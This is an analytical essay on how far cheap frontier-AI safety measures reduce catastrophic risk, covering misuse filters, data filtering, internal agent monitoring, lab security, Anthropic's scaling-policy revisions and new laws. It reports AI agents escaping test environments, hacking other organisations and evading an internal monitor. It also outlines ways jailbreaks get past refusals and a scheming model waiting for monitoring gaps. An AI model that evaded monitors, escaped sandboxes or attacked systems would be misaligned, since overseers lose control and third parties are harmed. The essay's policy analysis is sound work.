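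The index relies mostly on what companies choose to disclose, so a secretive company and a careless one can look the same. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely reveal this. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Uuk, who led the 2024 survey, also works at the institute. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies for publishing their models' weights, which lets customers build in their own safety controls and lets outsiders examine the model.

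Mistral has a point about scrutiny, but publishing the weights also lets people remove safety controls. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish the weights of their best models, and the institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in any of the three companies' models. A filter on these companies' own websites protects only against people who don't download the model.

The index's evidence is six months old and covers models that the leading companies have since replaced. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar overall pattern, with safety practices spreading unevenly and more slowly than AI itself.

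### Blocking dangerous requests

Companies have two main ways to stop a model from helping an attacker. They can train the model to refuse, and as a backup they can add a separate classifier that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that someone who can retrain a model may undo its refusals with just a few dozen harmful examples, and that others may get around them by rephrasing a request, hiding it in a story or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.

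The Future of Life Institute collected several tests of how well models resist misuse and attacks. The table shows three of them. HarmBench measures whether a model resists tricks designed to make it help with something harmful. The second test measures whether AI agents resist attacks, such as attempts to make them leak confidential information or ignore their instructions. The third uses expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse to answer.

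| Model | HarmBench (1 is safest) | Attacks on agents (0 is safest) | Dangerous virology questions (0 is safest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 44.5 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 41.5 | 84.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 68.0 | 99.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 90.1 | 43.9 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.80 | 75.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.99 | Not available | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 90.9 | 100 |
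| Mistral Large 3 | 0.47 | 90.9 | 100 |

Companies that had adopted more of the basic measures generally did better on HarmBench and against the attacks on agents. On HarmBench, for example, Mistral's model scored 0.47 and OpenAI's scored 0.99. Good safeguards are worth having if they account for most of that gap.

The virology scores are less encouraging. Alibaba could truthfully advertise its model's nearly perfect result on HarmBench, but the same model does nearly as badly as possible on virology, where a score of 100 apparently means that a model refused nothing. Grok does about as well as Claude on virology, even though xAI had adopted far fewer measures than Anthropic. Google DeepMind tests for dangerous abilities and invites outsiders in, yet its model refused almost none of the questions. This may be partly because Google DeepMind had concluded that the model fell short of its threshold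 for serious help with biological weapons, so it had less reason to make the model refuse. Even so, the procedures a company follows are a poor guide to what its model will do.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a single safeguard, because the models differ in many other ways. To measure a filter's effect, a company has to run the same attacks on the same model with the filter on and off. It should also measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks and how much extra computing it needs. A filter that stops 95 percent of attacks is well worth using if it blocks one harmless request in 10,000, but biologists will stop using the product if it blocks one in ten.

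The classifiers block some harmless requests. A reader of Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) described asking Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped mid-sentence, apparently because the setting included genetically engineered characters. The larger burden for Anthropic was probably building the classifiers into its products and dealing with customers' complaints, which Karnofsky described.

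Stein-Perlman, who tracks what AI companies do about safety, reviewed the evidence four of them had published by late summer 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their filters were fairly robust, though not a complete safety case. Google DeepMind had revealed almost nothing about its own. xAI reported that its model answered none of the harmful requests in a test, or 1 percent when the tester used a jailbreak. However, the model still didn't refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin.

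Stein-Perlman also warned that some filters looked adequate but might not always be switched on. This proved true at Anthropic, where 133 million exchanges with contractors went unfiltered. A laboratory test would not have revealed the gap, because it measures how well a filter works when it is running.

Bounties are a cheap way for companies that spend billions on computing to keep looking for weaknesses. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's biology questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. But an unclaimed bounty is only weak evidence that a filter is secure, because someone who finds a jailbreak might make more money by keeping it secret.

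### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A filter works only while the developer controls the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data should still help if someone steals or downloads the model, because the model never learned the material.

Suppose a developer removes material on cyberattacks from the training data, and this cuts a new model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 percent. The previous model scored 30 percent.

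In this example the measure works, but the new model is still far more dangerous than the old one. The removal cuts the rise in the score from 60 points to 50, so it offsets a sixth of the increase from one model generation to the next.

A ten-point drop might matter more than it seems. If an attack takes ten steps, and the model's chance of completing each step equals its test score, the chance of completing all ten falls from 35 to 11 percent. If the attacker can try each step twice, it falls only from 90 to 66 percent, and with more attempts the difference nearly disappears. The removal is therefore most useful against an attacker who gets few chances, for example because the target notices the first failure and locks everyone out.

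The Frontier Model Forum reports that filtering training data can reduce some dangerous abilities, but that researchers are still studying how well it works. It gives two reasons why filtering isn't enough on its own. First, the same knowledge often has good and bad uses, so removing everything that could help someone make a dangerous virus would also make the model worse at helping with vaccines. Second, a model can infer some of the missing information by combining harmless facts. An attacker who has a forbidden document can also paste it into the conversation or use it to train the model further. Methods that try to remove knowledge from a finished model have a similar weakness, since a little extra training may restore it.

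Anthropic has tried to limit hacking skills in a different way. While training Claude Opus 4.7, it experimented with reducing the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks without reducing its other abilities. It then judged the model to be roughly as capable at hacking as the previous one. The experiment may have prevented a large improvement, or the model might not have improved much anyway. Comparing scores with and without the change would show which.

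### Watching AI inside the company

Filters and data removal mainly protect against people misusing AI. Of the basic measures, monitoring a company's own AI agents deals most directly with misalignment.

By the spring of 2026, OpenAI was using one of its strongest reasoning models to monitor the actions and written reasoning of its internal coding agents. The model alerted staff if an agent seemed to go against its user's wishes or break the company's security rules. As described, this system was better than anything the Future of Life Institute found at the other eight companies.

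That summer, OpenAI let two outsiders, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the system (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). From July 21 to August 11, they studied OpenAI's code, internal documents and instructions to the monitoring model, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI was monitoring, and whether an agent could in principle disable or subvert the system. They found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring some of its agents' activity and that an agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways.

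OpenAI has since extended the system to monitor every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and error) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers. Simple probes check a model's internal activity for warning signs. An AI reviewer and then an investigating agent look more closely at suspicious cases. After a further automated investigation, people decide how to respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits samples of current activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring as one part of a longer chain of measures that begins with keeping models in isolated environments during research.

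This is probably the best example so far of an inexpensive measure doing some good. Two people spent three weeks on it, which costs very little compared with training a model, and found real weaknesses in a safeguard that OpenAI was relying on. It also shows why outside testers need deep access. Someone who could only use OpenAI's products could not have learned how much internal activity the company was missing.

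The effect of the monitoring itself is harder to judge. OpenAI had already described its system publicly when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The system didn't prevent that attack, one of the most serious incidents of the year, though it may have caught other misbehaviour earlier. Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on July 21, so their findings don't show how well the new version works.

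Monitoring also affects how much a company can gain from incident reporting, the measure that experts in the 2024 survey liked best. A company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Anthropic took seven months to discover the break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the law had required it to report every incident within a day, the report would still have come in August.

### Keeping thieves out

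Ordinary computer security should be the easiest measure to evaluate, because break-ins are common. An insurer can compare break-in rates between thousands of customers who require a second step to log in and thousands who don't. But an AI company would learn only part of what it needs to know from this comparison, because a foreign state that wants a particular model will keep trying, whereas a criminal who can't get into one ordinary business can move on to an easier one.

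In 2025, Stein-Perlman thought the leading models needed SL3 security, enough to stop criminal gangs. Google DeepMind claimed only SL2, the level below. Stein-Perlman guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and considered xAI's claim that it was safe from criminals very implausible. Anthropic claimed to be well protected against organised crime, but just before it had to meet its own standard, it had removed many insiders from the threats the standard covered. This exclusion also affects protection against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever the employee can.

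By December 2026, the unnamed sources in the *Financial Times* put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If they and Stein-Perlman are both right, OpenAI gained less than one full level in more than a year, and possibly almost nothing. This is weak evidence because neither rating is a measurement, but it gives no reason to think that basic security has improved as fast as the models it protects.

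### From blocked requests to percentage points

Researchers have measured how often models refuse, how well they hack and whether a monitoring system has weaknesses. Converting these results into a change in the risk of catastrophe requires several further guesses, so none of this evidence supports a figure like "from 30 to 20 percent" for that risk.

Suppose the total risk is 30 percent, with 4 points from people misusing models that companies control, 4 from people misusing models they have stolen or downloaded, and 22 from misalignment. Suppose filters stop 90 percent of the people in the first group. If half of those blocked switch to a downloaded model and succeed just as often, the filters reduce the total risk by 1.8 points instead of 3.6. To bring the total down to 20 percent, other measures have to remove another 8.2 points. If all of that comes from misalignment, they must cut misalignment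 risk by more than a third.

Misuse filters are among the easiest safeguards to test, but Stein-Perlman considers the problem they address relatively small. Models with weak safeguards already exist, so a company only has to avoid giving attackers more help than those models do. Companies could also restrict access to their models if misuse became serious. Stein-Perlman thinks misalignment and theft by states are much larger dangers, and that companies are much less prepared for them. Someone who worries mainly about engineered viruses would consider misuse a larger problem and should value filters more.

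Attackers also adapt to safeguards. A benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, but a determined person will keep inventing new ones until something works. A scheming model could behave well until it found a gap in the monitoring. A test from last year may therefore overstate how much protection a safeguard gives now, unless the company keeps testing its defences with new attacks and fixing the weaknesses it finds.

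Companies often use several safeguards together for this reason, but if the same way of disguising a request gets past both a model's refusal training and its classifier, the classifier adds little protection. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both separately and together, which can reveal a shared weakness, at least for the attacks the testers thought of.

The evidence doesn't rule out a cut of ten points, either. A monitoring system that catches one clumsy attempt at sabotage could lead a company to fix a problem that would otherwise have killed everyone, and no benchmark would measure that benefit. People who believe in the larger figure rely mostly on such possibilities. They may be right, but their confidence has to come from their view of how AI goes wrong, because the measured results are about smaller and more ordinary failures.

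## Whether a modest goal weakens the demand for a strict one

Even if basic measures cut the risk by only a few percentage points, they are worth having unless they make stricter ones less likely. A company praised for its misuse filters may feel less pressure to show that its models are safe, and lawmakers who have required safety reports may think they have dealt with AI. But basic measures could also make stricter ones more likely, because people often find it easier to ask for a second measure once the first is in place.

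Anthropic provides the fullest real case. It published a strict goal in 2023 and replaced it with a more modest one in February 2026.

### What the early policy promised

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) of September 2023 was the first of its kind. It listed levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, combines filters against chemical and biological misuse with better protection against theft. Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company described the policy as a public commitment to "keep risks below acceptable levels" or else not train or deploy the model.

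This was close to a demand for high assurance, though Anthropic never said how much risk was acceptable. A footnote in the first version also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate.

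Many people overlooked the exception or thought it would never matter. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the two lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

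| What AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security of about SL4 |
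| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust | Describe its models, monitoring and level of risk in public reports | Make a strong argument that AI won't commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Log and review all critical development work, run ambitious security projects and submit its risk reports to outside review | Make a strong argument that state hackers, company insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

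The right-hand column is essentially a list of demanding safety cases. The last would have to cover misuse by the company's own chief executive. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but says it can't commit to following them alone, because a company that paused while others continued would lose influence, and the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

Two new kinds of document replaced the old pledge. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable, and says are not hard commitments. A *risk report*, due every three to six months, describes the current level of risk, whether high or low.

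Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a risk report differs from a safety case. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and says people are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it exists. If these phrases mean 2 percent and 60 percent, the chance that such misalignment exists and people fail to prevent the harm is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. A company can publish that figure in a risk report and keep going, but the same figure would fail a safety case with a limit of 0.25 percent.

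Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, according to its list of changes (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside review of a risk report.

It also counted AI research as automated if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because of automation. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If models normally become the equivalent of nine times bigger each year, they would have to become the equivalent of 81 times bigger in a year.

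### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had been pushing for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to a five-kilometre race, where someone trying to set a personal record will get a better time than someone trying to set a world record. The old policy's main success was the misuse filters. Everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly promised them, so staff who got in the way met resistance.

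Results on security were mixed. Some employees thought ASL-3 meant that even a skilled colleague with authorised access couldn't steal a model, while others had a much easier standard in mind. The company worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attackers.

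Staff generally understood the next level to require protection against state hackers, possibly within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this without pausing development or slowing it down about as much as a pause would. People could try measures that would probably fail, or they could make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

He also thinks the pledge distorted the company's assessment of risk. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model hadn't. He felt this pressure himself, but he doesn't believe it led to unreasonable decisions.

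On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold. The removal is consistent with Karnofsky's claim that the old rules made honest assessment difficult, but also with a company changing its limits when it gets close to crossing them.

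### The grey zone

The designers of the first policies hoped that tests would show when a model became dangerous, early enough for other companies and governments to react. Karnofsky now considers this hope a mistake. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping amateurs build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap the *grey zone*.

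Suppose a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model would enable an amateur to make a deadly virus. It can't honestly tell the public that the model is safe. But if it stops work and asks Congress to stop its rivals, the rivals will answer that by the company's own estimate the model is probably harmless. Karnofsky expects companies to remain in this position for a long time. He thought that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also argues that a proposal to stop is more convincing when it comes from the leading company.

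This is a good argument against relying on one company to pause, but a much weaker one against a law that puts the burden of proof on developers. Under such a law, a company in the grey zone would fail to meet the standard, and so would any rival in the same position. Karnofsky seems to agree. If political will surged, he would want governments to enforce the industry-wide recommendations, in a system inspired by how American regulators approve medicines.

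### What the critics object to

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions, but he is glad the company announced the change in advance. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. He thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people who break promises should still answer for it. So even harsh critics don't generally want Anthropic to follow the old policy just because it promised to.

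Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, argues that while people believed Anthropic's promise, the company and its staff used the policy to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict laws. If he is right, the policy gave lawmakers less reason to act, because a company had apparently agreed to restrain itself. People usually expect that harm from a modest goal, but this policy set a strict one.

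Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, described the aim differently. He said the commitments were meant to make strict laws more likely by showing that the rules worked, and that trying the rules voluntarily first would keep bad ones out of legislation. But he admitted that many employees, including him, had made the policy sound more ironclad than it was, and he called this poor judgement. Neither of them gave an example of a law that passed or failed because of the policy, so it is hard to say who is right.

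Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the false impression. But he wants people to judge the new policy on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is wrong. He thinks companies will be afraid to admit mistakes if people treat every correction as a betrayal. His argument would be more persuasive if outsiders had some other way to hold a company to its word. Public anger was the main penalty for breaking the old policy, and outsiders give up that penalty if they agree not to be angry.

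GovAI's reviewers disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it kept its pledge to do so, it would either honour the pledge and fall behind, or use the exception and have a reason to exaggerate how little its own models added to the total risk. The reviewers thought it was better for Anthropic to drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risk.

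The reviewers still worried that a report concluding the risk is too high, while the company carries on, would be a less credible sign of danger than a pause. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, many modelled on Anthropic's, and the reviewers worried that these companies might copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports. They also thought that if Anthropic couldn't act safely alone, its own reasoning implied that it should campaign harder for regulation.

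Karnofsky says regulators could conclude from the change that the companies' safety standards are empty promises, since the companies don't plan to follow them, or that companies can't keep the risk low without regulation. He thinks both are mostly true, so he doesn't see much value in hiding either.

### What Anthropic did under the new policy

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to be more honest about danger once an alarming conclusion no longer forced it to stop. The evidence so far fits this expectation, since Anthropic raised one of its risk estimates in August and disclosed embarrassing failures. It also let METR review part of its first risk report before the policy required this. METR (2026) wrote one review of the original text and another that anticipated changes to it, which suggests that outside scrutiny had some effect.

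The clearest example may be from November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic first wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI research, and wrote in a later version that it "has met" it. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, relied on another organisation's account of the filing, so it is not the strongest source. If this is accurate, Anthropic's announcement would have required it, under its old policy, to have protection against state hackers, use the exception or pause. Its security was reportedly still no better than SL3, although it recommends roughly SL4 for the industry at this threshold.

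In February, Anthropic set a roadmap goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. It was moderately confident that it could do this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, using an automated system. This supports Karnofsky's view of achievable targets. However, Anthropic chose the target and judged whether it had succeeded, and an earlier goal on the roadmap was only to launch some research projects.

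Anthropic then slowed down, though no rule required it to. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which reproduces a TechCrunch article, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security. It will also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

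Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of it. But smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. The company's shares also rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, which suggests that investors weren't alarmed.

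Few people had predicted this. Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock market filing in October that it would not pace AI development alone. He had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. A six-week slowdown during which the share price rose probably doesn't meet that test, but it shows that a company can drop its promise to pause and still choose to slow down.

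It is less clear that the new policy caused the delay, which came after a researcher's public resignation, calls for a slowdown from several chief executives and months of criticism from former allies of Anthropic. A company facing that much pressure might have slowed down under either version of the policy.

### Whether a modest rule becomes a floor or a ceiling

Amodei thinks good practices spread through competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, competition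 will bring every company up to a standard that is still far too low.

A modest law could have a similar effect. Suppose the risk is 30 percent, and a strict law that would cut it to 1 percent has a 10 percent chance of passing. Campaigning only for the strict law then reduces the risk by 2.9 points on average. Suppose instead that lawmakers first pass a modest law that cuts the risk by one point. If the strict law still has a 10 percent chance, the average reduction is 3.8 points. If the modest law makes people complacent and the chance falls to 5 percent, the reduction is 2.4 points, which is worse than not passing the modest law. If the modest law raises the chance to 15 percent, the reduction is 5.2 points. A modest law's effect on later laws can easily matter more than its direct effect on safety.

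California offers some evidence. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to avoid causing a disaster and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security", which is the complacency argument applied to the stricter law. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

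California's milder law may then have limited what New York could do. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 banned releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it much closer to California's law, which has no such ban. But New York might have ended up with no law if California hadn't provided a template that the governor would accept.

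A federal law could turn a modest rule into a ceiling much more directly through *preemption*, which forbids states to pass their own laws on the same subject. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees, and would allow preemption only on the specific points that the federal law already covers. People who want strict rules can therefore support a modest disclosure law if it leaves states free to go further, and oppose it if it doesn't.

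The early scaling policies did become a floor in one sense, since laws including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act build on them, according to GovAI. Karnofsky agrees that requiring companies to have such a policy has become a large part of the most promising regulation, but he says lawmakers haven't come close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause.

### What the new laws require

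SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a policy on catastrophic risk, follow it, and describe its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. It must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and it may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

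SB 53 sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. A company could write a policy that tolerates a large risk and comply by following it, as long as it didn't mislead anyone about the danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing. The law therefore makes basic measures compulsory but contributes to the strict goal mainly by providing information.

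The European rules go further. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a developer promises to go ahead with a model only if it judges the serious risks, including loss of control, to be acceptable. The developer must set its criteria in advance and allow a margin for error. This has the basic form of a safety case, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, as Anthropic did under its old policy.

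The important difference is that a regulator can now object. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within weeks, after their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law does not cover such tests because it exempts research. If the Commission wins that argument and decides what counts as acceptable, a rule that started as self-assessment could become fairly strict without new legislation.

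Britain's proposal is at a much earlier stage. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Most of these are basic measures. Burnham's demand that humans always keep control of AI is much stricter if he means it literally, since no developer can yet show that humans will keep control of far more capable systems. But without a test for it, governments could easily sign up to the principle and companies could easily claim to have met it.

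Amodei's own proposal, published the same day, would give government agencies more power than any of these. Agencies could block the training or use of a model that reaches certain abilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The proposal answers GovAI's complaint that Anthropic should be campaigning for stronger rules. But it doesn't require proof of very low risk, because the risk can remain large even after safeguards improve a great deal.

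### Whether political will is still scarce

When Karnofsky defended the new policy in February, he was disappointed by how little interest there was in regulation that could keep the risk low. The public is worried now. In a poll published in October 2026, AP-NORC found that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast and 8 percent think it is developing too slowly. In a September poll cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

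People who are concerned about AI may not be willing to accept a slower economy in return for lower risk, and neither poll asked them to choose. The midterm elections in November are also ambiguous. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also says that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while those favouring safety did well, and considers strong legislation much more likely than before. President Trump would still have to sign it, but his administration has moved a little in this direction. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports steps similar to placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

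Shlegeris thinks governments would act drastically if they believed the yearly risk of AI takeover was 10 or 20 percent. If he is right, modest laws suggest that governments don't believe the risk is that high. Such laws would also do little to prevent a strict response later. A government that became convinced of the risk would be unlikely to hold back just because it already required incident reports.

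The argument's weak point is that governments can be partly convinced. Suppose a minister thinks there is a one in ten chance that Shlegeris is right about a yearly risk of 15 percent, and that otherwise there is no risk. The minister should then estimate the risk at 1.5 percent a year, which is 150 times the frequency American regulators allow for reactor core damage. That would justify very strict rules. But the minister may also see a nine in ten chance that the rules would be an expensive mistake, and settle for inspections and a waiting period. This partial conviction looks more like the politics of late 2026 than either indifference or alarm does.

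In that situation, a modest law could weaken the case for a strict one if it produced bland reports that reassured the minister, but could strengthen it if the reports revealed things that the companies would otherwise have kept quiet. The disclosures of 2026 were mostly of the second kind. OpenAI and Anthropic described agents that hacked other organisations, and calls for stricter rules grew. Not all of this was due to the disclosure laws, since outsiders noticed some of the attacks themselves and Anthropic published its most revealing document voluntarily. Still, there is little sign that the first laws made people complacent.

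There is therefore much more political will for basic measures than Karnofsky found in February. Several governments already require them, and the chief executive of a leading company is asking for more. Political will for the strict goal is harder to judge, because none of these governments has yet set a limit on the risk of catastrophe and stopped a company that couldn't show its risk was below that limit.

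## How the best use of effort depends on political will and on who is acting

Governments may or may not start enforcing strict limits on AI risk before the most dangerous systems arrive, so people deciding what to work on have to guess how much political will there will be by then. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations, from a strong international agreement to almost no effort.

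### Greenblatt's five plans

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, under a strong agreement | About ten years | Develop AI slowly and invest heavily in safety |
| B | The US government | One to three years | Use the country's lead for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Use up the company's lead on safety, then hand off to AI |
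| D | A small team inside the company | Whatever the team can manage with little computing power | Get safety research out of the AI and prepare a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none | Try to increase political will |

In a *handoff*, people let AI systems take over most of the safety research and strategic decisions. Under Plan C, this would happen fast and probably with makeshift methods. Plan D roughly matches Shlegeris's scenario of ten concerned employees.

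Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. His figure for Plan D was about 45 percent, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent, because reaching 7 percent would take a nearly ideal agreement.

These figures leave out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. Greenblatt told Shlegeris in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that he saw a 35 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI and a 50 percent chance of any catastrophic outcome. So about 15 points come from other failures, such as power grabs. A plan that put all advanced AI under one authority could lower the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI but raise the risk of a power grab.

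Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D, and he thinks the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. He weighs how likely each situation is as well as how dangerous it is.

### Working out what to do

To compare two kinds of work, we calculate a total for each. We multiply the chance of each situation by the number of percentage points the work would take off the risk in that situation, then add up the results.

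Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation with 50 staff can choose between three projects, one of which is a campaign for an international agreement. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance of little political will, a 25 percent chance that a careful company leads, and a 5 percent chance of an international agreement. The risk from AI is 45 percent with little political will and 19 percent with an agreement. The organisation gives its campaign a 2 percent chance of producing an agreement where there would otherwise be little political will, which would cut the risk by 26 percentage points.

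| Project | Points saved with little will | Points saved with a careful leader | Points saved under an agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safeguards | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.65 |
| Research towards a high-assurance safety case | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Campaign for an agreement | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Basic safeguards are clearly the best choice when the campaign has a 2 percent chance of success. If that chance rises to 10 percent and nothing else changes, the campaign reduces risk by 1.82 points on average and becomes the best choice. The two projects are equally good at about 9 percent, and I doubt anyone can tell in advance whether a campaign has a 5 or a 10 percent chance of success.

 

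Research towards a safety case reduces risk more than basic safeguards do if an agreement is likely. With a 50 percent chance of an agreement, a 10 percent chance of a careful leader and a 40 percent chance of little political will, the research reduces risk by 2.6 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the safeguards. Two people who agree about what each project would achieve can therefore still choose different projects because they expect different political conditions.

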